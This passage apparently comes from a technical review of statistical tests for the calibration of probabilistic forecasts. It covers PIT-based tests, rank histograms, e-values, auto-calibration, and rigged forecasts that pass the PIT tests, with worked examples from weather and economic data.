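In the last row, 50 outcomes are about as informative about bias as three independent ones. A likelihood-ratio test that Jeremy Berkowitz proposed in 2001 detected the error in 33 per cent of these samples. But the test assumes exactly the form of dependence that Knüppel used in this simulation, and with its usual critical values it rejected 9 per cent of correct forecasts.

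Knüppel applied the test to forecasts of the exchange rate between the Swiss franc and the US dollar, with 385 monthly forecasts at each horizon. At horizons of two to five months, the forecasts were all too wide by about the same amount, with a spread ratio of around 0.88. The p-values were 0.027 and 0.039 at two and three months, but 0.197 and 0.166 at four and five, even though the longer-range forecasts were not better calibrated. Knüppel suggests that stronger dependence at the longer horizons reduced the test's power.

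#### Simulated critical values

Rossi and Sekhposyan instead keep D and the Cramér-von Mises statistic and change the critical values. From the PIT values, they estimate how much the empirical CDF varies at each point and how the variation at different points is related, allowing for dependence over time. They then simulate random curves with that pattern and record the largest absolute value of each. The 95th percentile of these values is the critical value for D. Critical values have to be simulated again for each data set because the dependence differs.

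In their simulation of two-step-ahead forecasts, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov version rejected between 5 and 12 per cent of correct forecasts, and still about 7 per cent with 1,000 outcomes. The dependence there was mild, so the false-alarm rate may be further off at long horizons. They measured power only for one-step-ahead forecasts, using 960 outcomes drawn from a mixture of a normal and a lopsided distribution. The test rejected normal forecasts 8 per cent of the time when the lopsided part had a weight of 0.30, 52 per cent of the time at 0.45, and always at 0.60.

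They also tested the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1981 to 2011. Each quarter the panel gives probabilities for inflation and output growth in the current calendar year and the next. The scaled D was 3.98 for current-year inflation, 3.73 for next year's inflation, 1.53 for current-year growth and 0.82 for next year's growth. The critical value was 1.34, so only the forecast of next year's growth passed.

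However, that critical value applies to independent PIT values, and the four quarterly forecasts for a year share a single outcome. If the four PIT values for each year were identical, there would be only about 30 separate observations and the scaled D would be half as large. Both inflation results would still be clear rejections, at about 2.0 and 1.9, but current-year growth would pass at 0.77. The forecasts change during the year, so the right adjustment is smaller, but the evidence against the growth forecasts is still weaker than it looks.

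Knüppel notes that several studies of overlapping forecasts also report p-values from tests that assume independence. Nobody knows how often those tests give false alarms in such data, so it is unclear what their p-values mean.

### Forecasts of counts

Forecasts of whole numbers violate the assumption of continuity. Suppose an epidemiologist forecasts the weekly number of cases in a small district with a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with mean 1. The probability of no cases is 0.368, so the PIT value F(y) is 0.368 in a week without cases, 0.736 in a week with one, and 0.920 in a week with two. Because the PIT value is never below 0.368, D is at least 0.368 even if the forecasts are exactly right. With 13 or more outcomes, this is above the critical value, so the test always rejects.

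The usual solution is to spread each outcome at random over the range of probability that belongs to it. If the outcome is k, the randomised PIT value is

u = F(k−1) + v·[F(k) − F(k−1)],

where v is a random number between 0 and 1 and F(−1) is 0. A week without cases then gets a value anywhere between 0 and 0.368, and a week with one case gets a value between 0.368 and 0.736. For a calibrated forecaster, u falls in the interval belonging to k with probability F(k) − F(k−1), which is exactly the interval's length, and it is uniform inside the interval. It is therefore uniform over the whole range, and the standard critical values apply again. The formula printed by Funk and colleagues starts from F(k) instead of F(k−1), which must be a slip, since it could produce values above 1.

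The drawback is that two testers with the same data can get different p-values. Funk and colleagues averaged the p-value over ten sets of random numbers and found the remaining variation negligible. Averaging is harmless when the sets give nearly the same p-values, as they do when counts are large and each interval is short. When they disagree, the average tends towards the middle of the range, so a calibrated forecaster gets one below 0.05 less than 5 per cent of the time.

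Randomising works badly when nearly every count is zero. If the forecast gives 95 per cent probability to no cases, and there are none, the PIT value is the random number v multiplied by 0.95. Most of the variation in the PIT values then comes from the random numbers.

In 2009, Claudia Czado, Tilmann Gneiting and Leonhard Held proposed a version without random numbers, which Paul and Meyer have programmed for R. Each outcome adds an equal share to the histogram, spread evenly over its interval, so every tester gets the same histogram. But the spreading also removes some of the chance variation, so a standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the resulting curve would be too lenient.

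### Ensembles and rank histograms

An ensemble forecast consists of a limited number of simulated values, called members. If an ensemble has nine members, the observed temperature can have any of ten ranks, from below all the members to above them all. If the observation is statistically indistinguishable from the members, every rank is equally likely. A rank histogram shows how often each rank occurs, and *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* describes how to use these histograms to diagnose errors in an ensemble's mean and spread.

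Weather researchers have mostly tested rank histograms with the chi-square test. *Alternatives to the Chi-Square Test for Evaluating Rank Histograms from Ensemble Forecasts* (2005) notes that this test ignores the order of the ranks. Shuffling the bars of a sloping histogram doesn't change the chi-square statistic, even though the slope is what indicates bias. The paper recommends the Watson and Anderson-Darling statistics, which are more powerful in small samples and very sensitive to the faults that ensembles usually have.

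Choulakian, Lockhart and Stephens, in *Cramér-von Mises statistics for discrete distributions*, worked out versions of these statistics for data in ordered categories. With N observations in k categories, let Z_j be the observed minus the expected number in the first j categories, p_j the probability of category j, and H_j the probability of the first j together. Then

A² = (1/N) Σ Z_j² p_j / [H_j(1 − H_j)].

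This is the continuous statistic with the gaps measured only where one category ends and the next begins.

In one experiment, ten people chose their favourite among five prints of a photograph, ordered by tone. The counts were 0, 1, 0, 5 and 4. The Anderson-Darling statistic A² is 3.83, with a p-value of about 0.009, while the chi-square statistic is 11, with an exact p-value of 0.04. If the same counts had come in the order 0, 5, 0, 4, 1, the chi-square statistic would still be 11, but A² would drop to 0.79, almost exactly its average when all the categories are equally likely. The same calculation applies to ten observations ranked within a four-member ensemble, where the original order would suggest that the forecasts were too low.

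The large-sample distribution of the discrete A² is very close to that of the continuous one. When k categories are equally likely, the discrete statistic is, in large samples, the sum of the first k − 1 terms of the continuous statistic, with the same weights, so its average is 1 − 1/k. With five ranks, the 5 per cent critical value is about 2.3 instead of 2.492. For an ensemble of 50 members, the difference is too small to matter. Choulakian and colleagues found the large-sample critical values accurate with as few as ten observations.

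In their simulations with 20 observations, the statistics based on cumulative counts were much better than chi-square at detecting a steady trend across the categories. Watson's statistic was the best at detecting U-shaped probabilities, which an ensemble with too little spread would produce in a rank histogram. A² was about as good as chi-square at detecting the U shape, and they recommend A² for general use because trends are common.

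These discrete versions account for ranks being whole numbers, but they still assume independence. *Rank Histograms and Correlations* (2010) shows that correlation over time and correlation between ensemble members both distort the histogram, and demonstrates a way to filter out these effects on forecasts for 90 US weather stations. Neighbouring stations cause a similar problem, since one misjudged storm can spoil the forecasts for all of them on the same day. Anyone who pools stations needs to choose ones far enough apart or treat each day as a single observation.

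Measurement error can also make a good ensemble look too narrow. If the members represent the true temperature and the thermometer adds an error with half the ensemble's standard deviation, the spread ratio is √1.25, or about 1.12. With enough observations, any of these tests will reject the forecasts, even though the mismatch comes from the noisy readings. Adding random errors of the same size to the members before ranking the observation among them corrects this.

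## Tests with more power against particular errors

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Anderson-Darling tests are *omnibus* tests, which means that with enough outcomes they reject almost any forecast whose PIT values aren't uniform. A *directed* test is designed to detect one kind of error, such as forecasts that are too narrow, and may have no power against others. With only ten or twenty outcomes, a directed test can detect an error that an omnibus test would usually miss.

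### Why no test is powerful against everything

Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved that any test of fit has appreciable power against only a limited number of unrelated errors. Two errors are unrelated if the patterns they produce in the density of the PIT values are uncorrelated, as with the slope produced by bias and the U shape produced by overconfidence. There are infinitely many such patterns, because the density can have finer and finer ripples.

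The proof compares the test's decision with likelihood ratios. Let K measure how easy an error is to detect, defined so that the best one-sided 5 per cent test against that error rejects with probability Φ(K − 1.645). K grows with the size of the error and the square root of the number of outcomes.

- Score the test 1 if it rejects and 0 if it doesn't. For a calibrated forecaster, this score has variance 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.
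- The likelihood ratio for an error has variance exp(K²) − 1 if the forecaster is calibrated.
- The test's power against the error, minus 0.05, equals the covariance between the score and the likelihood ratio.
- Likelihood ratios for unrelated errors are uncorrelated, so their squared correlations with the score add up to at most 1.

Together these give a bound on the test's total power. Summing over any set of unrelated errors of the same visibility,

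Σ (power − 0.05)² ≤ 0.0475·[exp(K²) − 1].

K is about 2 for fifty outcomes from a forecaster with a spread ratio of 1.2. When K is 2, the best test against a single error rejects 64 per cent of the time, and the right-hand side of the bound is 2.55. A test can therefore have more than 55 per cent power against at most ten unrelated errors, and more than 15 per cent power against at most 254. Against all the others, it does little better than a test that rejects at random. The bound is loose, since the best test against a single error accounts for only 0.35 of the 2.55.

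Janssen derived the bound for the Brownian bridge, then showed that it holds at every sample size for a suitable family of distributions. *New Tests of Uniformity on the Compact Classical Groups* (2016), a paper on random rotations and similar transformations, calls the same limit well known.

Janssen's follow-up, *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, shows that even the best attainable power flattens out as the number of directions grows. When a large-sample test gives equal weight to several unrelated errors and only one is present, covering more errors increases the number of outcomes needed to detect it. For an 80 per cent chance of detection, a test covering two errors needs roughly 1.2 times as many outcomes as a two-sided test of that error alone. The ratio rises to roughly 1.5 for four errors, 2.1 for ten and 2.7 for twenty.

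Janssen recommends finding out which errors the tests in one's software detect best, and choosing a test to suit the application. The Anderson-Darling test, for example, is better at detecting bias than other errors.

### A test aimed at overconfidence

For normal forecasts, the best test against overconfidence uses the sum of the squared errors, with each error measured in forecast standard deviations. In the ten temperature forecasts, this sum is 19.8, above the 5 per cent critical value of 18.31, so the test rejects calibration (p = 0.031). D and A² gave p-values of 0.97 and 0.59 for the same errors.

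A two-sided version also rejects forecasts that are too wide. It rejects when the sum is below 3.25 or above 20.48, each of which has a 2.5 per cent chance of happening if the forecasts are calibrated. The ten forecasts pass this version, with a p-value of 0.062.

The next table gives the percentage of forecasters that each test rejects with ten outcomes. The figures for D and A² come from Guchenko's simulations:

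| Error in the forecasts | Sum of squares, one-sided | Sum of squares, two-sided | Anderson-Darling | Kolmogorov-Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread ratio 0.5 | under 1 | 78 | 1 | 5 |
| Spread ratio 0.7 | under 1 | 24 | 1 | 4 |
| Spread ratio 1.5 | 62 | 52 | 33 | 13 |
| Spread ratio 2 | 92 | 88 | 72 | 25 |
| Bias of half a standard deviation | 14 | 10 | 33 | 27 |

The one-sided test almost never rejects forecasts that are too wide. Both the one-sided and two-sided versions are poor at detecting bias, because bias raises the squared errors only slightly. The two-sided test is better for a tester who cares equally about both kinds of width error, since its power is ten percentage points lower than the one-sided test's at a ratio of 1.5 but 78 points higher at a ratio of 0.5.

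The tester must choose the direction before seeing the outcomes. Suppose a tester sees that the ten errors are large and runs the one-sided test for overconfidence, but would have tested for underconfidence if the errors had been small. This tester will reject 10 per cent of calibrated forecasters, because there is a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each direction. If the tester also looks for bias in either direction and reports the most striking of the four results, the false-alarm rate is about 19 per cent. The ten forecasts therefore fail at the 5 per cent level only if the tester had already decided to look for overconfidence.

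A tester may have good reason to decide in advance which direction of error to test for. Formenti and colleagues point out that a bank's risk managers worry more about underestimating volatility than overestimating it, since an underestimate can leave the bank with too little capital. The tester can also choose a direction based on earlier forecasts from the same source, as long as the new test excludes them.

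### Kuiper's and Watson's statistics

Some statistics use the same empirical CDF as D but are better at detecting errors of width. Kuiper's statistic adds the largest gap above the diagonal to the largest gap below it:

V = max[i/n − u(i)] + max[u(i) − (i−1)/n].

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic D is the larger of the empirical CDF's maximum distances above and below the diagonal, and Kuiper's V is their sum. When forecasts are too narrow, the empirical CDF tends to be above the diagonal in the lower half and below it in the upper half, so both distances contribute to V. Bias moves the whole curve in one direction, so one distance stays small and adds mostly noise to V.

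Stephens corrects Kuiper's V for small samples by multiplying it by √n + 0.155 + 0.24/√n and comparing the result with 1.747 at the 5 per cent level. At a spread ratio of 1.5, the largest true gaps above and below the diagonal add up to 0.194, and the critical value of V falls to that size at about 80 outcomes. The critical value of D falls to the size of a single gap at about 190 outcomes. If the forecasts are biased by half a standard deviation, the corresponding numbers are about 75 for V and about 45 for D.

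Watson's statistic makes a similar change to the Cramér-von Mises statistic W²:

U² = W² − n(ū − ½)²,

where ū is the average PIT value. The subtraction removes the part of W² that comes from an overall shift of the PIT values, which is the part that responds most to bias.

Statisticians introduced V and U² for points on a circle, such as wind directions. Unlike D and W², these statistics don't depend on which direction counts as zero.

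According to Stephens, D and W² tend to reject the same samples as each other, as do V and U². He therefore suggests always looking at both W² and U². Running each test at the 2.5 per cent level keeps the overall false-alarm rate within 5 per cent. Neither V nor U² rejects calibration for the ten temperature forecasts. The corrected values are 0.96 for V and 0.05 for U², against critical values of 1.747 and 0.187.

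### The asymmetric Anderson-Darling statistic

To make A² more sensitive to forecasts that are too narrow, Formenti and colleagues raise the scaled squared gaps to a power β:

A²(asym) = ∫ [F_n(u) − u]^(2β) / [u(1−u)/n]^β du.

With β = 2, the statistic averages the fourth power of the gap, measured in standard deviations. A gap of three standard deviations then counts 81 times as much as a gap of one, compared with 9 times in A². The formula treats the two tails alike; the test is called "asymmetric" because it has more power against forecasts that are too narrow than against those that are too wide.

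With five outcomes and a spread ratio of 1.5, the new test rejected 40 per cent of forecasters, while the ordinary Anderson-Darling test rejected 22 per cent. The gain was similar with 20 outcomes. Both tests had about the same low power against forecasts that were too wide. The new test also did better when the outcomes had fat tails but the same variance as the forecast.

The 40 per cent is close to the 43 per cent maximum for any test in this case. Most of that power comes from the single most extreme outcome. If the lowest PIT value is a very small number u, it adds about 1/(n²u) to the new statistic but only −ln(u)/n to A². With five outcomes and a PIT value of 0.001, these contributions are about 40 and 1.4. A much simpler test rejects if any of the five outcomes falls outside its forecast's central 99 per cent interval. It has almost the same false-alarm rate and rejects 36 per cent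 of forecasters at a ratio of 1.5.

Because the statistic depends on extremes, its average for a calibrated forecaster is infinite. Rare samples produce enormous values, but the test is still valid because its critical values come from simulation. The sum printed by Formenti and colleagues stops at the highest PIT value and omits the stretch from there to 1. The omission hardly matters when forecasts are too narrow, because the highest PIT value is then usually near 1, but it matters when all the outcomes are much lower than forecast. For five PIT values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, the printed sum is about 78, while the full statistic is about 427.

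### Neyman's smooth test

In 1937 Jerzy Neyman proposed a test that combines a few chosen directions. De Gooijer describes it as a compromise between omnibus tests and tests aimed at one alternative. The tester rescales each PIT value to w = 2u − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. If m₁, m₂, m₃ and m₄ are the averages of w, w², w³ and w⁴, the first four components are

c₁² = 3n·m₁²

c₂² = (45/4)n·(m₂ − 1/3)²

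c₃² = (7/4)n·(5m₃ − 3m₁)²

c₄² = (9/64)n·[35(m₄ − 1/5) − 30(m₂ − 1/3)]².

The first four components of Neyman's smooth test respond mainly to errors in the forecast's mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis. If the forecaster is calibrated and the sample is large, each component approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The components are uncorrelated, so the sum of the first k can be compared with a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom.

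A² uses the same components with unequal weights:

A² = c₁²/2 + c₂²/6 + c₃²/12 + c₄²/20 + …

Neyman's test gives equal weight to the first few and ignores the rest. Its width component therefore counts as much as its bias component.

For the ten temperature forecasts, c₁ and c₃ are zero because the errors are symmetric. The other two components give c₂² = 2.56 and c₄² = 1.12. The sum is 3.68, well below the 5 per cent critical value of 9.49 for four components. On its own, c₂² is also below the critical value of 3.84 for one component.

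De Gooijer simulated forecasts that ignored the correlation between two quantities. The c₂ component was the most powerful test, followed by the four-component test, and D was the weakest. Each forecast produced two PIT values, which De Gooijer combined by taking either their product or their ratio. The product gave c₂ more power when the true correlation was negative, and the ratio did when it was positive, so choosing the better combination required knowing the sign of the correlation.

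De Gooijer also applied the tests to a model of one-minute price changes in the S&P 500 index and its futures in May 1993. Both c₂ and the four-component test, using the ratio, rejected the model with 200 and with 300 forecasts, but D did not. He concluded that the model had missed some of the variability in prices. A rejection by D alone would not show what a model had missed. But a tester who checks four components separately at the 5 per cent level will wrongly reject about 19 per cent of calibrated forecasters, so it is safer to use the components to describe the error after the combined test has rejected.

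De Gooijer quotes the statisticians John Rayner and Donald Best, who ended a review of goodness-of-fit tests with the advice "Don't use those other methods — use a smooth test!" The results that Covington and Miller report for 200 outcomes are more mixed. The table shows the percentage of samples that each test rejected for each of their six distributions with a bump or gap:

| Departure from uniformity | Neyman, two components | Anderson-Darling | Kolmogorov-Smirnov |
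|---|---|---|---|
| Bump at the edges | 77 | 84 | 19 |
| Gap at the edges | 81 | 53 | 11 |
| Bump in the middle | 54 | 39 | 59 |
| Gap in the middle | 33 | 21 | 38 |
| Bumps near the quartiles | 11 | 39 | 52 |
| Gaps near the quartiles | 15 | 26 | 39 |

The two-component test is weakest near the quartiles because PIT values of about 0.21 and 0.79 add almost nothing to c₂, and equal numbers of extra values at these two points cancel out in c₁.

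### Berkowitz's test on normal scores

Jeremy Berkowitz's 2001 test converts each PIT value u to a *normal score*, z = Φ⁻¹(u). If the forecasts are right, the scores are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, whatever the shape of the original forecasts. For a normal forecast, the score is the forecast error divided by the forecast's standard deviation. The tester fits a normal model to the scores, estimating the mean, the standard deviation and the correlation between successive scores, then measures how much better this model fits than one with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation.

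Without the correlation, the likelihood-ratio statistic is

LR = Σz² − n − n·ln(s²),

where s² is the average squared deviation of the scores from their own mean. In large samples, the 5 per cent critical value is 5.99, from the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. Allowing for correlation as well raises it to 7.81.

For the ten temperatures, s² is 1.98 and LR = 19.8 − 10 − 6.83 = 2.97, so the test does not reject calibration. It uses the same sum of squares as the one-sided test that rejected calibration, but it also tests for bias in either direction and for forecasts that are too wide. Testing the width alone would lower the critical value to 3.84, which is still above 2.97.

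Normal scores reflect how extreme a PIT value is, which has little effect on D. A PIT value of one in a billion becomes a score of −6, which adds 36 to the sum of squares. This makes the test sensitive to surprising outcomes and to errors in the forecaster's calculation of very small probabilities. For simulated forecasts, a floor on the PIT values also limits the scores. For example, a floor of 1/3,002 gives a lowest score of −3.4.

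The test checks only the mean, variance and correlation of the scores, so it has little power against forecasts that are wrong only in the shape of their distribution. Knüppel's moment test, which handles overlapping forecasts, can detect some of these errors because it also uses the third and fourth moments of the PIT values.

### Tests proposed in 2025 and 2026

Two recent tests are designed to detect many kinds of error while losing less power than A². Covington and Miller's PITOS examines the sorted PIT values in pairs. If the forecaster is calibrated, any one sorted value determines the exact distribution of any other. In the ten temperature forecasts, for example, the second-lowest PIT value is 0.0668, so the lowest should be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.0668. It is 0.0062, about 9 per cent of the way up, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.19.

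PITOS calculates such p-values for every sorted value on its own and for a fixed list of pairs, with more pairs near the two ends of the range. With 200 outcomes, this gives 10,797 p-values. To combine them, the test converts each one to tan[π(½ − p)], averages the results and converts the average back to a single p-value. A few very small p-values can then produce a rejection even if most of the others are unremarkable. Because the p-values depend on one another, the combined p-value is slightly too small, so Covington and Miller multiply it by 1.15.

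On the six distributions with bumps and gaps, PITOS was far more powerful than A², D and Neyman's test. Covington and Miller presented these distributions as cases where the popular tests do badly, so their broader comparison is more informative. For it, they drew 1,000 random distributions from each of eight families and simulated 1,000 samples of 100 outcomes from each distribution. PITOS usually ranked highest when there were outliers, bumps or gaps. Neyman's test usually did better than PITOS when the PIT values had light tails, as they do when forecasts are too wide. For distributions close to uniform, A², Neyman's test and the Cramér-von Mises test did better than PITOS, although every test's average power was between 28 and 34 per cent.

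PITOS is also good at detecting PIT values restricted to a limited set, such as 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. The other tests rejected these about as often as they rejected truly uniform values. PITOS's sensitivity can be a drawback when checking forecasts, since it may reject good forecasts only because someone rounded the probabilities.

Guchenko's test starts from normal scores. It simulates a million sets of scores from a calibrated forecaster, sorts each set and finds the *principal components* of the sorted scores, which are the uncorrelated combinations that account for most of their variation. The first is proportional to the average score, the second is a measure of spread, and the third compares the centre with the tails. The test sets limits on every component so that 95 per cent of the simulated sets are within all of them, and rejects if any component is outside. The components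 that vary most get the largest share of the false alarms, so most of the power goes to bias and then to width. These are the percentages rejected:

| Outcomes | Error in the forecasts | Guchenko's test | Anderson-Darling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Spread ratio 0.5 | 38 | 1 |
| 10 | Spread ratio 1.5 | 47 | 33 |
| 10 | Spread ratio 2 | 84 | 72 |
| 10 | Bias of half a standard deviation | 27 | 33 |
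| 10 | Right mean and variance, strongly skewed | 27 | 11 |
| 50 | Spread ratio 0.8 | 27 | 7 |
| 50 | Spread ratio 1.2 | 36 | 21 |
| 100 | Spread ratio 0.8 | 64 | 23 |
| 100 | Spread ratio 1.2 | 60 | 35 |
| 100 | Fat tails (t, 5 degrees of freedom) | 81 | 31 |

Guchenko's test gains the most over A² against fat tails with 100 outcomes. It also has much more power against forecasts that are too wide, where A² is especially weak, but A² is still better against bias. At a ratio of 1.5 with ten outcomes, the two-sided test based on the sum of squares has more power than Guchenko's test, rejecting 52 per cent of the time, but Guchenko's test also detects bias and errors of shape.

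Most of these alternatives change the mean, spread or tails of a normal distribution, which the leading components measure. Guchenko reports that his test doesn't work as well for some other distributions, and that three earlier tests by Jin Zhang perform about as well overall. His test and PITOS were each evaluated on alternatives selected by their own developers, so a tester with a different error in mind should simulate that error before choosing between them.

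### E-values for forecasts that arrive one at a time

All the tests above assume that the tester fixes the number of outcomes in advance. A weather service that checks its forecasts every day would like to stop the test as soon as something is clearly wrong. Arnold and colleagues make this possible with *e-values*. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the forecaster is calibrated, so a large e-value is evidence against calibration.

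An e-value is like the payoff from a fair bet against the forecaster. The tester starts with one unit of money and, before each outcome, chooses a probability density g on the range from 0 to 1. The outcome's PIT value u then multiplies the tester's money by g(u). If the PIT values are uniform, the average multiplier is the area under g, which is 1, so the tester gains nothing on average. If the PIT values cluster where g is high, the money tends to grow.

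For one-day-ahead forecasts, the tester multiplies the daily e-values together. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this running product ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent for a calibrated forecaster. The tester can therefore check the product every day and reject calibration the first time it reaches 20.

Suppose the tester suspects overconfidence and always uses the U-shaped density

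g(u) = 1 / [π√(u(1−u))].

The coldest of the ten temperatures, with a PIT value of 0.0062, multiplies the money by 4.1, while an outcome at the forecast median multiplies it by 0.64. After all ten days the money has been multiplied by 4.3, far short of 20. A tester who had bet on normal outcomes with the observed spread ratio of 1.41 would have multiplied it by only 4.4.

But the order of the outcomes matters. If the two days with errors of 2.5 had come first, followed by a day with an error of 1.5, the product would have been 21 after three days. The tester could have stopped there and rejected calibration, even though the next seven days would have brought the product down to 4.3. The rejection would be valid because the 5 per cent limit allows for stopping at a favourable moment.

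Testers usually don't know which bet to make, so Arnold and colleagues learn the direction of the error from the data. They use beta distributions, whose densities can slope up or down, form a U or form a hump. Before each outcome, they fit the distribution to all the earlier PIT values. This doesn't break the rule about choosing the direction in advance, because each bet is fixed before the outcome it applies to. Early estimates are unreliable, so by default they set the first ten e-values to 1, and ten temperatures would therefore provide no evidence. Their software also ignores PIT values of exactly 0 or 1, so an outcome the forecast treated as impossible doesn't count against it.

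#### The price in power

A tester who can stop at any time needs stronger evidence than one who tests once. For ten outcomes and a bet on a spread ratio of exactly 1.5, the final product reaches 20 only if the sum of squared errors is at least 25.4, compared with 18.3 for the best fixed-sample test. If the forecaster's ratio is 1.5, the product has a 34 per cent chance of being at least 20 after the tenth outcome, while the fixed-sample test has a 62 per cent chance of detecting the error. Checking after each outcome recovers some of the difference, because the product may reach 20 earlier and then fall below it.

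Arnold and colleagues simulated 360 outcomes 5,000 times for each of many combinations of bias and wrong width. When the tester could stop early, the e-values based on beta distributions had about the same power overall as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. They were better at detecting wrong widths and worse at detecting bias. When the tester looked only at the final product of the e-values, the rejection rates were lower than those of the ordinary tests.

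When forecasts made h days ahead overlap, the tester keeps h separate products, each using every h-th outcome, and averages them. The tester must also raise the threshold to be free to stop at any time. One version averages the highest value each product has reached and compares that average with 20·e·ln(h), where e is about 2.718. The threshold is then about 38 for forecasts two days ahead and 135 for forecasts twelve days ahead.

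#### Weather forecasts at 22 German stations

Arnold and colleagues applied e-values to about five years of daily temperature, wind and rain forecasts for 22 German weather stations. Their densities came from a more flexible family than the beta distributions, and they used the first year of outcomes to estimate a starting density. On the island of Helgoland, the evidence against the day-ahead temperature forecasts grew in the first half of each year and levelled off in the second. Temperatures tended to be higher than forecast from January to June, while the forecasts for the rest of the year were fairly well calibrated. The weather service could use this pattern to correct its seasonal adjustment.

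In Schwerin, day-ahead wind forecasts were biased in one direction until the end of 2011 and in the other direction afterwards. The two errors nearly cancelled in the histogram of PIT values for the whole period, which looked almost flat. At the end of 2011 the product was above 10 million, which corresponds to a p-value below one in 10 million. It ended close to zero because the bets were based on earlier outcomes and lost once the bias reversed.

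## Errors that uniformity tests miss at any sample size

Some errors leave the PIT values exactly uniform. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Anderson-Darling tests then reject the forecasts 5 per cent of the time, however many outcomes there are.

Gneiting and colleagues compared several forecasters in a simulation, following an example that the meteorologist Thomas Hamill published in 2001. Each outcome comes from N(μ, 1), the normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, with a new μ drawn from N(0, 1) each time. One can think of μ as everything that today's weather reveals about tomorrow's temperature. The *ideal* forecaster knows μ and issues N(μ, 1). The *climatological* forecaster always issues the wider distribution N(0, 2). The *unfocused* forecaster knows μ but issues an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + τ, 1), where τ is +1 or −1 at random.

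For the climatological forecaster, the proof of uniformity takes two lines:

- The outcome is μ plus an independent error. Each has variance 1, so over all occasions the outcomes follow N(0, 2).
- The forecast F is always N(0, 2), so F(Y) is uniform.

For the unfocused forecaster, measure everything from μ. Let x be the point where the upward-shifted forecast (τ = +1) has cumulative probability p, so that p = ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x−1)]. The downward-shifted forecast has the same shape one unit lower, so it reaches p at x − 1. The outcome falls below x with probability Φ(x) and below x − 1 with probability Φ(x−1). Each shift happens half the time, so

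P(PIT value ≤ p) = ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x−1)] = p.

Every forecast is wrong, but the errors cancel when the tester pools the PIT values. When the shift is upward, 69 per cent of outcomes fall below the forecast median, and when it is downward, 31 per cent do. The average is 50 per cent, and the errors cancel in the same way at every other percentile.

In Hamill's example, the forecast is N(μ + ½, 1), N(μ − ½, 1) or N(μ, 1.69), each a third of the time. The errors almost cancel, so the distribution of the PIT values differs from the uniform one by at most 0.0032. The critical value of D falls to that size only at about 180,000 outcomes. If the forecast instead had a constant bias of half a standard deviation, the critical value would fall to the size of the difference at about 45 outcomes.

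Exact cancellation may be rare in practice. *A Strategic Predictive Distribution for Tests of Probabilistic Calibration* (Taylor, 2020) cites James Mitchell and Kenneth Wallis's objection that such examples bear little resemblance to real time series. If μ persists from day to day, the climatological forecaster's PIT values are correlated, and a test of independence can detect this. But partial cancellation does occur, as in the Schwerin wind forecasts, whose bias changed direction.

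### Auto-calibration

A forecast is *auto-calibrated* if the outcome has the forecast distribution, given the forecast:

P(Y ≤ y | F) = F(y) for every y.

A forecast is auto-calibrated if, across all the days on which the forecaster issues the same distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2023) explain in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* that no transformation, such as a shift or a wider spread, can improve an auto-calibrated forecast. An auto-calibrated forecast has uniform PIT values, but a forecast can have uniform PIT values without being auto-calibrated, unless the outcome can take only two values.

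The climatological forecaster is auto-calibrated, as Gneiting and Resin point out. It always issues the same distribution, and the outcomes follow that distribution. Its fault is a lack of information, which a calibration test that uses only forecasts and outcomes shouldn't detect.

The unfocused forecaster is not auto-calibrated. Suppose the forecast is centred at 2. Then either μ is 1.5 and the shift was upward, or μ is 2.5 and the shift was downward. The forecast gives the two cases equal weight, but the first is about seven times as likely because μ is usually near 0. Outcomes on such days therefore average 1.62 rather than the forecast mean of 2.

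Another check compares the average of all the forecast distributions with the distribution of the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues call agreement between the two *marginal calibration*. The unfocused forecaster fails this check, since the average forecast has a variance of 2.5 and the outcomes have a variance of 2. But forecasts can pass both this check and the PIT check and still mislead their users. Gneiting and Resin construct a case with three equally common situations and three ranges of outcome, with probability spread evenly inside each range:

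| Situation | Forecast: low, middle, high | True probabilities: low, middle, high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 2 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 3 | 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

On average, the forecast and true probabilities of each range are both one third, and the PIT values are uniform. But when the forecaster gives the middle range a 50 per cent chance, the outcome falls there 80 per cent of the time.

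### Forecasts designed to pass

Taylor shows that a forecaster who knows nothing about the outcome can pass any test that uses only the PIT values. For a temperature forecast, the recipe would be:

1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
2. Forecast a temperature of −1,000 degrees with probability u and +1,000 degrees with probability 1 − u.

Suppose that each day a forecaster independently draws a random number u, uniform between 0 and 1, then assigns probability u to an impossibly low temperature and 1 − u to an impossibly high one. Any real temperature lies between the two, so the forecast's cumulative probability there, which is the PIT value, equals u. The PIT values are therefore uniform and independent regardless of the weather.

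Taylor tried a version of this on 10,000 simulated series, replacing the two points with very narrow normal distributions 100 standard deviations either side of the average. With 100 outcomes, Berkowitz's test rejected these forecasts about 5 per cent of the time, the same rate as for the true distribution. It rejected honest forecasts from the right kind of model, estimated from only ten observations, 63 to 96 per cent of the time.

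Anyone who looked at the forecasts would spot the trick, but Taylor notes that nobody may look when a forecasting competition involves many methods or series. A rule that discards every method that fails a calibration test could then favour the nonsense forecast over the genuine one.

Taylor's remedy is to add the forecast median to the regression in Berkowitz's test:

z_t = c + φ·z_{t−1} + β·(forecast median) + error,

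where z_t is the normal score of the PIT value at time t. If the forecasts are calibrated, c, φ and β are all zero and the error has variance 1. In the rigged forecasts, a median of +1,000 means that u was below a half, so high medians go with low PIT values and β is negative. The extended test rejected all the rigged forecasts when there were at least 100 outcomes. The median works better here than the mean, because a forecaster can choose the two extreme temperatures to make the mean equal to a sensible point forecast.

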